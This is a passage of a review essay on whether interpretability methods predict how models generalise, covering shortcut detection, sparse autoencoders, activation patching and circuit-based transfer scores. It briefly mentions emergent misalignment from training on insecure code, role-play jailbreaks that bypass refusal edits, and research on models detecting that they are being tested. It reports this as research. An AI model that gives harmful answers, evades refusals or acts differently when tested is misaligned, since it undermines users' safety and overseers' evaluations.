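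The cause-for-concern results are harder to interpret. The gradient maps of the spurious and normal models were only weakly similar. This difference might help reveal a shortcut, but a developer usually has no normal model to compare with. Two normal models might also have quite different maps, in which case a difference would not indicate a shortcut.

The researchers tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how sensitive the model's output for a class is to a concept, which the user defines with examples, such as images with tags. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but had trouble with the blur. When they tested only for medical concepts, such as the wrist, the results gave no sign of a planted shortcut. The other method lists the training images that most influenced a prediction, which helps only if the user happens to choose a test image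 containing the shortcut.

Finally, 200 people took part in a blinded study. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers randomly chose which participants to tell about possible shortcuts. They then asked everyone how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Spurious model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, told |
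|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad (feature attribution) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the TCAV group clearly rejected the spurious model, and only when the researchers had told its members about possible shortcuts. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these explanations can confirm a visible shortcut that the user already suspects, but are ineffective for finding an unknown one.

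The medians are slightly more encouraging. Among participants who had not heard about shortcuts, those with SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the spurious model 3, one point below the normal model, while those without explanations rated the two equally. But a 3 is the middle of the scale and probably wouldn't stop a deployment.

The cause-for-concern measure also assumes that the user never sees an image with the signal. This is realistic for a hospital that receives a finished model without its training data. The model's developer is more likely to see such images, because a signal common in the training data will usually be common in the held-out test set too, as the tags were in the horse photographs.

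### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that Adebayo and colleagues' measures are hard to interpret. In a simple test with invented explanations, a map of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, close to the 1.000 for an ideal map. They propose training a classifier to tell from an explanation whether the model behind it uses a shortcut. The classifier's accuracy measures how much information the explanation contains. An accuracy of 50% means the explanation contains none that the classifier could use.

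For each of three planted signals (a square, a stripe and noise), they trained 100 models that used the signal and 100 that didn't. The classifier learned from explanations of 70 models of each kind and was tested on the rest. On simple pictures of three-dimensional shapes, it identified the shortcut models from feature attribution maps with 98.7% to 100% accuracy. It did almost as well on images that lacked the signal and belonged to other classes, where people could see nothing suspicious in the maps. On simpler two-dimensional shapes, its overall accuracy with such maps was 72% to 83%.

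So the explanations contained information that people could not use, and Cardozo and colleagues recommend research on how to extract it. But the classifier had learned from 70 models with the same shortcut it then had to detect, and a developer looking for an unknown shortcut has no such examples. A stronger test would be to train the classifier on models that use squares and stripes, then check whether it recognises models that use noise.

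### Removing a concept from a model

Once people have identified a shortcut, they can sometimes remove it without collecting new labelled data. Kauffmann and colleagues found that CLIP used logos to recognise garbage trucks. When they added a logo to every picture in a test with eight types of vehicle, CLIP's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. After they disabled the parts of an early layer that responded most to text, accuracy was 85.2% on the original pictures and 85.0% on those with logos. The repair did not reduce accuracy on this task, but it presumably would on one that requires reading, such as recognising shops by their signs.

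In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) made more selective changes to a classifier that used the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies. In its training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so there was no way to tell from the labels whether the classifier should use profession or gender.

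Single neurons in such models often respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite activations x as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

x = Σ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + error

Here vᵢ is the direction that represents feature i, fᵢ(x) is how active the feature is (zero for most features on any given text), and b is a constant. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as words associated with women. The repair had four steps:

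1. The researchers estimated how much the classifier's output would change if they set each feature to zero, and found 67 features that mattered.
2. They read texts that strongly activated each feature and judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession.
3. They set those 55 features to zero.
4. In one version, they then trained the classifier further on the same biographies.

They tested the results on biographies of equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The main baseline, concept bottleneck probing, classifies a biography only by how similar its activations are to those for a list of chosen concepts.

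| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on the worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 67.7% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then further training | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% |

The repaired classifier did about as well as one trained on balanced data, even though Marks and colleagues used no labels that separated gender from profession. The repair reduced how often its answers matched the person's gender from 87.4% to 52.0%, close to chance. Removing 55 neurons instead of features raised accuracy on profession only to 75.5%, even though the researchers used the balanced data to choose the neurons.

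This is good evidence that human judgement can change how a classifier generalises. It is weaker evidence that people can find an unknown shortcut this way, because the researchers had built the data around gender and knew about the problem when they judged the features. In a blinded version, people who did not know about the problem would judge the 67 features.

In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues applied a related idea during training. Their method, concept ablation fine-tuning, finds directions in a language model's activations that represent unwanted concepts and removes them while the model trains on a new task, so it can't learn to rely on them. One test concerned emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, leads a model to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The method reduced such answers about tenfold compared with ordinary training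 on the same data, without hurting performance on the training task.

### Readable features that do not transfer

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sparse autoencoder features help probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a language model's activations, cope with distribution shift. A probe that uses a few of these features might cope better if they represent meaningful concepts. On eight tasks with shifted test data, such as translated texts or altered names, probes that used autoencoder features often did worse than logistic regression on the raw activations.

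One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A feature described as "mentions of living rooms" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on their French translations. The feature did not respond to the French phrase at all. The description was accurate for English, but a reader could easily have assumed that the feature detected the concept in any language.

The researchers also had a language model rank the features by relevance and removed the lowest-ranked ones. This raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, much less than the shift had lowered it. Most of the loss therefore came from features that were relevant but too narrow, which deleting shortcuts can't fix.

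The autoencoder's features revealed a shortcut in one dataset, meant to test whether probes can distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's. A feature that responded mainly to punctuation reached an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. However, Kantamneni and colleagues could also find the shortcut without an autoencoder, by looking at which pieces of text most strongly activated an ordinary logistic regression probe.

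Sparse autoencoders have also done poorly in other tests. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found them worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts when the data were out-of-distribution. Partly for this reason, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial data with known features, of which autoencoders recovered only 9%. If autoencoders miss as much in real language models, someone reviewing their features could easily overlook a shortcut.

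These results are compatible with the repair of the biography classifier. Kantamneni and colleagues' probes selected the features whose activity differed most between the two classes, a rule that would also select gender features in the biographies. The repair worked because people rejected features that predicted the label well.

### Testing on shifted data instead

Developers can often tell whether a model will fail in a new setting by measuring its accuracy on labelled data from that setting, without interpreting the model. Ribeiro and colleagues exposed the bad text classifier this way, using web pages. Fifty pages would have been enough to detect the 37-point drop in accuracy, because Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% margin of error of about 19 percentage points for a sample of that size.

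Developers can also create a shift themselves, for example by pasting a logo onto test images. Such tests measure the failure directly, so a misleading map can't cause a false alarm. If a developer knows where people will use the model and can get representative labelled data from there, testing is enough to decide whether to deploy it. An explanation may still help with the repair, since a developer can't tell from an accuracy of 57% that the model relies on authors' names.

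Testing on new data won't expose a shortcut that the new data also contain, as when two hospitals both X-ray their sickest patients in bed. Testing may also take too long, as with a model that predicts ten-year survival. And a developer can't test for a change that nobody has thought of.

Few developers would think to test whether better image processing makes a model worse, but Kauffmann and colleagues describe a case in factory inspection where it did. A simple model compared pictures of products with pictures of flawless ones and missed 4% of defective products. When the researchers switched to better image-shrinking software that smooths edges, the model missed 26%.

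Before trying the new software, the researchers had used an explanation method that separates coarse from fine detail. It showed that the model relied partly on irrelevant fine detail in the background, which suggested that smoothing the pictures might cause trouble. They then made the model blur every picture before analysing it. Without the blurring, its F1 score, which accounts for both missed defects and false alarms, had fallen from 0.92 with the old software to 0.80 with the new. With the blurring, the score was 0.94 with the old software and 0.93 with the new.

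A developer planning a test has to imagine what might change, whereas with an explanation they may only have to recognise a suspicious feature. Recognising the feature was easier for the students who looked at the wolves. But explanations may not clearly show a shortcut such as a blurred background, even to somebody who suspects it. In that case, it is better to blur the background of some test images and count how many of the model's answers change.

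## Can experiments inside a model predict its behaviour on new inputs?

Researchers can change the activations inside a model while keeping its input the same. This shows what the changed part of the model does on the inputs they tested. For transferability, it would also have to help predict what the model does on new inputs. Two studies from 2025 made such predictions from a model's internals and did much better than chance, but their conclusions differ on whether the internal patterns that help with prediction have to cause the behaviour.

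### Changing one part of a network

The simplest internal intervention is ablation, which removes a component's contribution. The component might be a neuron, a layer or an attention head, which determines how much the model draws on each part of its input. Researchers replace the component's activations with zeros (zero ablation) or with their average over many inputs (mean ablation). Activation patching replaces them with activations from a different input:

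1. Run the model on a base input and record the output.
2. Run it on a source input and save the activations of the chosen component.
3. Run it on the base input again, but overwrite the component's activations with the saved ones.
4. Compare the output with the one from step 1.

An interchange intervention tests a hypothesis about what a component represents by copying the component's value from one run of the network into another. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and researchers think that one component holds the sum of the first two. The network outputs 6 for the base input 1, 2, 3 and 10 for the source input 4, 5, 1. If the hypothesis is right, copying the component from the source run into the base run should give (4 + 5) + 3 = 12. If the component holds only the first number, the output should be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. An ablation that only made the answer wrong would show that the component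 matters, but that result would fit many hypotheses about what the component does.

Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested a network that classifies sounds from pictures of their frequencies. They ran it on a recording of rain, but replaced the activations of one early module with those from a recording of a vacuum cleaner. The network's score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and its answer changed from rain to vacuum cleaner. Doing the same to either of the next two modules of the same kind also changed the answer. These modules therefore affect the classification of this recording, but a single pair of recordings can't show what they do for other sounds.

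These experiments take little compute. A patch takes one extra run, and attribution patching estimates the effects of many components from two runs and one gradient calculation. The experiments are also easy to repeat. A researcher can run the same input through the same network with and without an edit and keep everything else fixed, whereas a hospital can't treat the same patient twice under identical conditions. However, like any experiment on a model, they establish causes only within the model, not in the world.

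### Forecasting a model's mistakes

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, asked whether knowing how a language model answers ordinary questions helps to forecast its mistakes on unusual ones. They mainly studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, on five tasks:

- indirect object identification, which means completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name
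- PriceTag, where the model says whether an item's price lies between two bounds
- RAVEL, which tests factual knowledge
- MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects
- UnlearnHP, which tests whether the model follows an instruction.

Each task had two kinds of shifted input, made by changing something that shouldn't affect the answer. Examples include replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign, adding typing errors and translating the names. The model's accuracy fell from 96% to 91% on PriceTag with the new currency, and from 98% to 71% on the names task with rephrased sentences.

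Both of their methods start from an algorithm that earlier research had found in the model, and from the place where the model represents the algorithm's key variable. This place is usually a set of directions in the activations rather than a single neuron. If the rows of a matrix Q are perpendicular directions of length 1, the following formula swaps in the source's value of the variable and leaves everything else as it was:

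new activations = (I − QᵀQ) · base + QᵀQ · source

A search procedure adjusts Q until such swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts.

The first method, counterfactual simulation, tests whether the model has computed the variable properly for a new input. In the names task, the variable is whether the answer is the first or the second name. The researchers copy it from the new sentence into k ordinary sentences that the model gets right, and calculate

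score = (1/k) · (number of patched runs that give the expected answer)

If the variable has the value "first" and the model then gives the first name in 19 of 20 ordinary sentences, the score is 0.95. A low score suggests the model didn't use its normal method on the new sentence, so its answer is more likely to be wrong.

The second method, value probing, trains a simple classifier on ordinary inputs to read the variable's value from the same directions. The score is the classifier's probability for the most likely value. If that value is "first", a score of 0.98 suggests that the model represents it clearly, while 0.55 suggests a representation somewhere between "first" and "second". Neither method needs examples of wrong answers, which can be hard to collect for a model that is usually right.

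Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's confidence in its own output and with a correctness probe, a classifier trained on activations to separate right answers from wrong ones. The table gives AUCs on ordinary inputs and then on one kind of shifted input.

| Task and shift | Model's confidence | Correctness probe, end of prompt | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
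| PriceTag, new currency | 0.79 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.91 → 0.86 | 0.89 → 0.78 |
| Names, other language | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.61 | above 0.99 for both | 0.80 → 0.61 |
| MMLU, distracting text | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.79 → 0.81 | 0.80 → 0.77 |
| UnlearnHP, rephrased | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.94 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.77 | 0.77 → 0.65 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten shifted tests, and value probing did well only on some tasks. In-distribution scores are a poor guide to choosing a method. For example, the correctness probe for PriceTag was the best of the four methods on ordinary prices but tied for the worst when the currency symbol changed.

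The table compares methods as well as features, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of knowing which features are causes. A better comparison is to train the same correctness probe on the causal variable and on the rest of the activations. Averaged over the ten shifted tests, the probe scored 0.78 on the causal variable and 0.68 on the other activations, and the causal variable did better in seven of the ten. Huang and colleagues conclude that causal features are more robust, which is right in the sense that they predict better after a shift. But the score on the causal variable also fell further, from 0.90 on ordinary inputs, while the score on the other activations fell from 0.73. Counterfactual simulation's stability therefore seems to come partly from the method and not only from the choice of features.

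A feature can have a large causal effect on a model's output without being useful for predicting its behaviour. Some activations in early layers strongly affected the output but hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, probably because the model computes these activations correctly in both cases.

The approach also requires researchers to know which algorithm to look for. They know little about how the model answers MMLU questions on law or algebra, so Huang and colleagues used only the multiple-choice format, and the advantage over the model's own confidence was small. The shifts didn't change the task, so the results provide little evidence about forecasts for a new task. Each forecast requires the new input, so the method could flag a doubtful answer while people are using a model, but developers can't use it to predict months earlier whether the model will work in another hospital.

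### Forecasting which rule a model has learned

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025, revised 2026), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues forecast how models would behave on new inputs without looking at how the models process those inputs. They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to classify strings of brackets. The training data was consistent with two rules. One accepts any string with equally many opening and closing brackets. The other also requires proper nesting, which means that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point when the string is read from left to right.

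| String | Equal numbers? | Properly nested? | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | Yes | Yes | Training |
| (())) | No | No | Training |
|)( | Yes | No | Testing on new data |

The transformers had one to three layers and differed in their training settings and random seeds. All reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the ordinary kind, but they behaved differently on the new strings, a clear case of underspecification. On the new strings, 66 models accepted every string, as the counting rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90%, as the nesting rule requires. Another 18 mostly classified strings by whether the first bracket was an opening one, a rule that none of them followed on ordinary strings.

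Li and colleagues tried to predict the rule from the attention heads at the end of the string, where the model produces its answer. Some heads distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from all other positions. The researchers called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the relevant ordinary strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the new strings. About a third of the models that rejected most of the new strings had no hierarchical head.

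In models held out of the analysis, the presence of such a head predicted which ones followed the nesting rule with an AUC of 0.85. The training settings alone were a better predictor, with an AUC of 0.95, because the number of layers strongly influences which rule a model learns. But when the researchers held out every model with a particular combination of depth and regularisation, the AUC fell to 0.54 for the settings, close to chance, and to 0.73 for the heads. Examining a model's internals is therefore most useful when the model is unlike those whose behaviour people already know.

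Li and colleagues then ablated the heads by making them attend equally to every position. They distinguish two types of hierarchical head. Violation-detecting heads always attend to the positions that break the nesting rule, and removing their pattern made models follow the rule less on new strings. Sign-matching heads attend to those positions only if the last bracket is one of them, and otherwise attend to the rest. Removing their pattern made models follow the rule more, so these heads worked against the rule even though their presence was associated with following it.

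The sign-matching heads may predict the model's behaviour without causing it, as a symptom can predict a disease. If a training run leads a model to represent nesting, it may produce both the rule and some heads that don't help carry it out. Li and colleagues suggest that the sign-matching heads are either such side effects or parts that malfunction on new strings.

The contrast between prediction and causation is less sharp than the reversal suggests. The reversal appears when the researchers sort heads by what they do on the new strings. The forecast, however, uses what heads do on ordinary strings, and when the researchers sort them that way, ablating either type tends to weaken the nesting rule. About a quarter of the heads that match signs on ordinary strings switch to detecting violations on the new ones.

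That switch suggests that tests on ordinary inputs can miss a component's role. Ablating the heads lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, and this effect correlated only weakly (0.24) with the effect on new strings. A researcher who had only ordinary strings could have concluded that the heads hardly matter.

A second experiment used 79 larger transformers that turn English statements into questions. For example, "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" should become "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" In training, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front always gave the same result as moving the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules give different results for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", which the first rule turns into the ungrammatical "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" Li and colleagues looked for heads that attend to the main auxiliary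 on ordinary sentences, and the presence of these heads predicted use of the grammatical rule with an AUC of 0.76. Ablating them changed the models' behaviour on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average.

The two studies are compatible because they compare different things. Huang and colleagues compare answers from a single model and treat an answer as suspect if it bypasses the usual computation. Li and colleagues compare many models, so any feature that tends to accompany a rule can indicate which models follow it. They could establish that link only because they had trained hundreds of models and could test them all on the new strings, which a developer with one very large model cannot do.

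### Why an effect on tested prompts may not carry over

Joshi and colleagues, who sort claims about language models by Pearl's rungs, also show which rung each common method reaches.

| Method | What it establishes | Rung | What people may infer too quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | A concept can be read from the activations | Association | The model uses the concept |
| Sparse autoencoder with written descriptions | A description predicts when a feature is active | Association | The feature is that concept |
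| Activation patching or ablation | An edit changes the average output on the tested prompts | Intervention | This component is the mechanism |
| Steering, which adds a direction to the activations | The direction can control a behaviour | Intervention | The model represents the behaviour by that direction |

Even a sound intervention may not generalise, because its average effect can depend on the mix of prompts. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. Suppose an edit raises the refusal rate by 60 percentage points for openly harmful requests, but by only 5 points for those disguised as role-play. If 90% of the test prompts are open requests, the average effect is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 5 = 54.5 points. If only 20% of the harmful requests in actual use are open, the average effect is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 5 = 16 points.

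A developer who knows the effect of an edit inside the model for each type of prompt can recalculate the average effect for a new mix of those types, which is a simple case of transportability. This doesn't work for a type of jailbreak that nobody has tested. The edit may have no effect on that jailbreak, because the model may process it through other components.

To answer the counterfactual question about a particular harmful response, researchers can rerun the prompt with any edit they like. It is harder to decide which edit corresponds to a statement such as "if the model had recognised the danger", and what should stay fixed, because that requires a theory of how the model works.

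In the abstract of their ICML 2026 paper, Joshi and colleagues also treat predictions on unseen examples as counterfactuals, and describe them as often unverifiable in current studies. This seems too pessimistic about forecasts of a model's output, because researchers can check them by running the model, as Huang and Li and their colleagues did. Such forecasts don't need evidence from interventions either. An association is enough to predict which rule a model will follow, if that association also holds among the new models. A developer who wants to change the model needs causal evidence to predict what an edit would do.

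### Unnatural activations

An intervention may also produce misleading results on the prompts that researchers did test. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that patching activations often puts a network into states that no ordinary input produces. In the paper's simplest case, the natural values of two activations all lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first value from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre.

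Suppose a later neuron becomes active only when the two values add up to more than 1.5. Within the circle their sum never exceeds about 1.41, so the neuron is inactive in normal use. The patch raises the sum to 2 and activates it. If the output then changes, researchers may credit the patched component with an effect that comes from a pathway the model never normally uses.

Grant and colleagues found that three popular methods, including the kind of search that Huang and colleagues used, moved activations away from their natural distribution. They argue that this shift is harmless for many conclusions if it doesn't affect later layers, but harmful if it activates hidden pathways or sets up a change in behaviour that the test doesn't reveal. As a partial remedy, they added a penalty for unnatural activations to the search for directions to patch. This made the patched activations in a 7-billion-parameter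 language model more natural without reducing the accuracy of the interventions. On artificial tasks, a version of the penalty also made interventions work better out of distribution.

### Missed causes

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, describes two ways such experiments can overlook causes. One is when several components can each produce the same effect. If either of two attention heads is enough to make a model answer correctly, ablating only one changes nothing, so an experimenter who ablates one head at a time will conclude that neither matters. Ablating every pair would find them, but a model with 1,000 heads has 499,500 pairs, and groups of three or more heads may also produce the same effect.

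This makes the ablations in the English experiment hard to interpret. The heads may play no part in forming questions, or other heads may compensate for their loss. Li and colleagues regard a failed ablation as weak evidence against a proposed mechanism.

The other problem is that when one thing causes a second and the second causes a third, the third doesn't always depend on the first. In an example Mueller takes from philosophy, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker's life, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, an early component in a model may affect a later one, and the later one may affect the output, even though changing the early component doesn't change the output.

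Many methods keep only components that affect the final output, so they can miss the steps that build up an important feature. In Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues found a feature that helps to continue numbered lists, but their analysis did not explain how it arose. Mueller searched for the causes of that feature instead of the causes of the output, and found detectors for particular numbers in the first layer, then for sequences of numbers, and then for increasing sequences. Knowing these steps gives a better idea of which lists the feature will recognise. Including every step would make the explanation too long to read, so Mueller recommends using more varied data and testing explanations on inputs that differ in controlled ways from those used to find them.

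### Choosing the variables

To run an interchange intervention, a researcher must first choose a variable, such as "the answer is the first name". In the essay *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective*, an interpretability researcher argues that no formal method can make this choice. "Helpfulness" and "helpfulness that doesn't create legal risks for the provider" are different variables, and a claim that is true of one may be false of the other. The essay also lists interventions that turned out not to measure what people thought. In 2022, for instance, researchers used patching to locate the layers where a model stores facts. Later work found that these locations didn't predict which layers were best to edit, and that edits in random places could work equally well.

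The essay's remedy is to define each variable in plain language, have people check many samples by hand, and publish the checking procedure so that others can dispute it. This should reduce misunderstandings, but it can't show that the model uses those variables.

Forecasts on new inputs provide a further check. Huang and colleagues chose their variables by hand, but they had no control over whether the model would get translated sentences right. If the variables had been arbitrary labels, they would probably have been useless for predicting that. This check is especially valuable because, as the essay notes, a sufficiently flexible method can match any network to any algorithm, and there is no reason to expect a match that exists only because of this flexibility to predict anything new.

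### Success on a task as the test

Some researchers would stop searching for true mechanisms and judge interpretability by what it helps people do. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains why the company's interpretability team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to measuring its progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real goal. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, draws on Anthropic's research into whether a Claude Sonnet model detects that it is being tested, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

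On this view, the problems above matter only if they make a method worse at its task. An edit that produces unnatural activations is acceptable if it reliably prevents harmful answers, and a sign-matching head is a good warning signal regardless of its causal role.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it carries over to the real goal, and that working out when it will do so still requires knowing which features generalise. They mention the sparse autoencoder probes that failed under distribution shift. This problem is serious for proxy tasks drawn from a single distribution, but much less so if the task includes shifts like those the developer expects, because a method that depends on a fragile feature will then do badly. For shifts that nobody thought to include, a causal account may be the only guide, though the changing roles of the bracket heads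 show that it can also mislead.

### Turning forecasts into a score

Researchers have begun to develop general scores that use a model's circuits to predict how well it will transfer. A circuit is a set of components and connections that produces a particular behaviour. *Inside-Out*, a 2026 paper on vision transformers, proposes one score for choosing between models before deployment and another for monitoring a model afterwards. Neither needs labelled data from the new setting. On average, the first score's correlation with actual performance was 11.0% better than that of existing label-free measures, and the second's was 45.3% better.

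Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, propose a score that needs no data from the target setting at all. They extract a circuit for each class, such as "dog", in different domains, such as photographs and sketches, and measure how similar the circuits are:

score = average similarity for the same class − average similarity for different classes

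If a model's circuits for the same class have an average similarity of 0.9 across domains, and its circuits for different classes average 0.2, the score is the difference, 0.7. The score falls if the model recognises dogs differently in sketches than in other domains, or if its circuits for dogs and horses become more similar.

The researchers calculated the score for 48 models of four designs on PACS, a collection of pictures in four styles. The score's rank correlation with accuracy on a style left out of training was 0.88, compared with 0.58 for the best of three measures that compare activations. This is a strong result for image classifiers. But the models varied so much that their ordinary held-out accuracy may also have ranked them fairly well. The score would be most useful for separating models with equal held-out accuracy.

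Banerjee and colleagues also prove that the ranking becomes correct as the number of sampled domains grows, but they have to assume that models with higher accuracy in new domains have higher average scores. This assumption is most of what a developer would want them to prove. They support it with the correlation and with a proof for models that are perfectly accurate everywhere.

The proof also offers little assurance with few domains. It limits the probability of ranking two models in the wrong order to

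σ² / (M · m²)

where m is the true difference between their average scores, σ is the standard deviation of that difference across domains, and M is the number of domains. If m is 0.1 and σ is 0.2, the limit is 10% with 40 domains, but 100% with four, which is no guarantee at all.

In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) describe a competition they have organised on predicting the behaviour of language models. Entrants get an olympiad mathematics problem that a model has solved, and must predict whether the model would also solve variants of it. The organisers write each solution as a short program, so they can change, for instance, the lengths of a triangle's sides and calculate the new answer automatically. They planned a test set of 30 unpublished problems and at least eight models, which gives about 240 predictions to score.

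On a sample of the data, a probe on the model's activations was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on the model's confidence during its reasoning was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The margin of error around 69% would be about six percentage points if the 240 predictions were independent, but it is probably larger because several predictions concern the same problem.

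Entrants in the AIMO Interpretability Challenge may use activations, but also token probabilities and other statistics that don't require interpreting the model. A high score would therefore count in favour of interpretability only if the method clearly beat one based on the model's confidence. The results did not appear to be public in early December 2026. The Fields Model Initiative's website for the challenge lists a workshop for entrants on 11 December.
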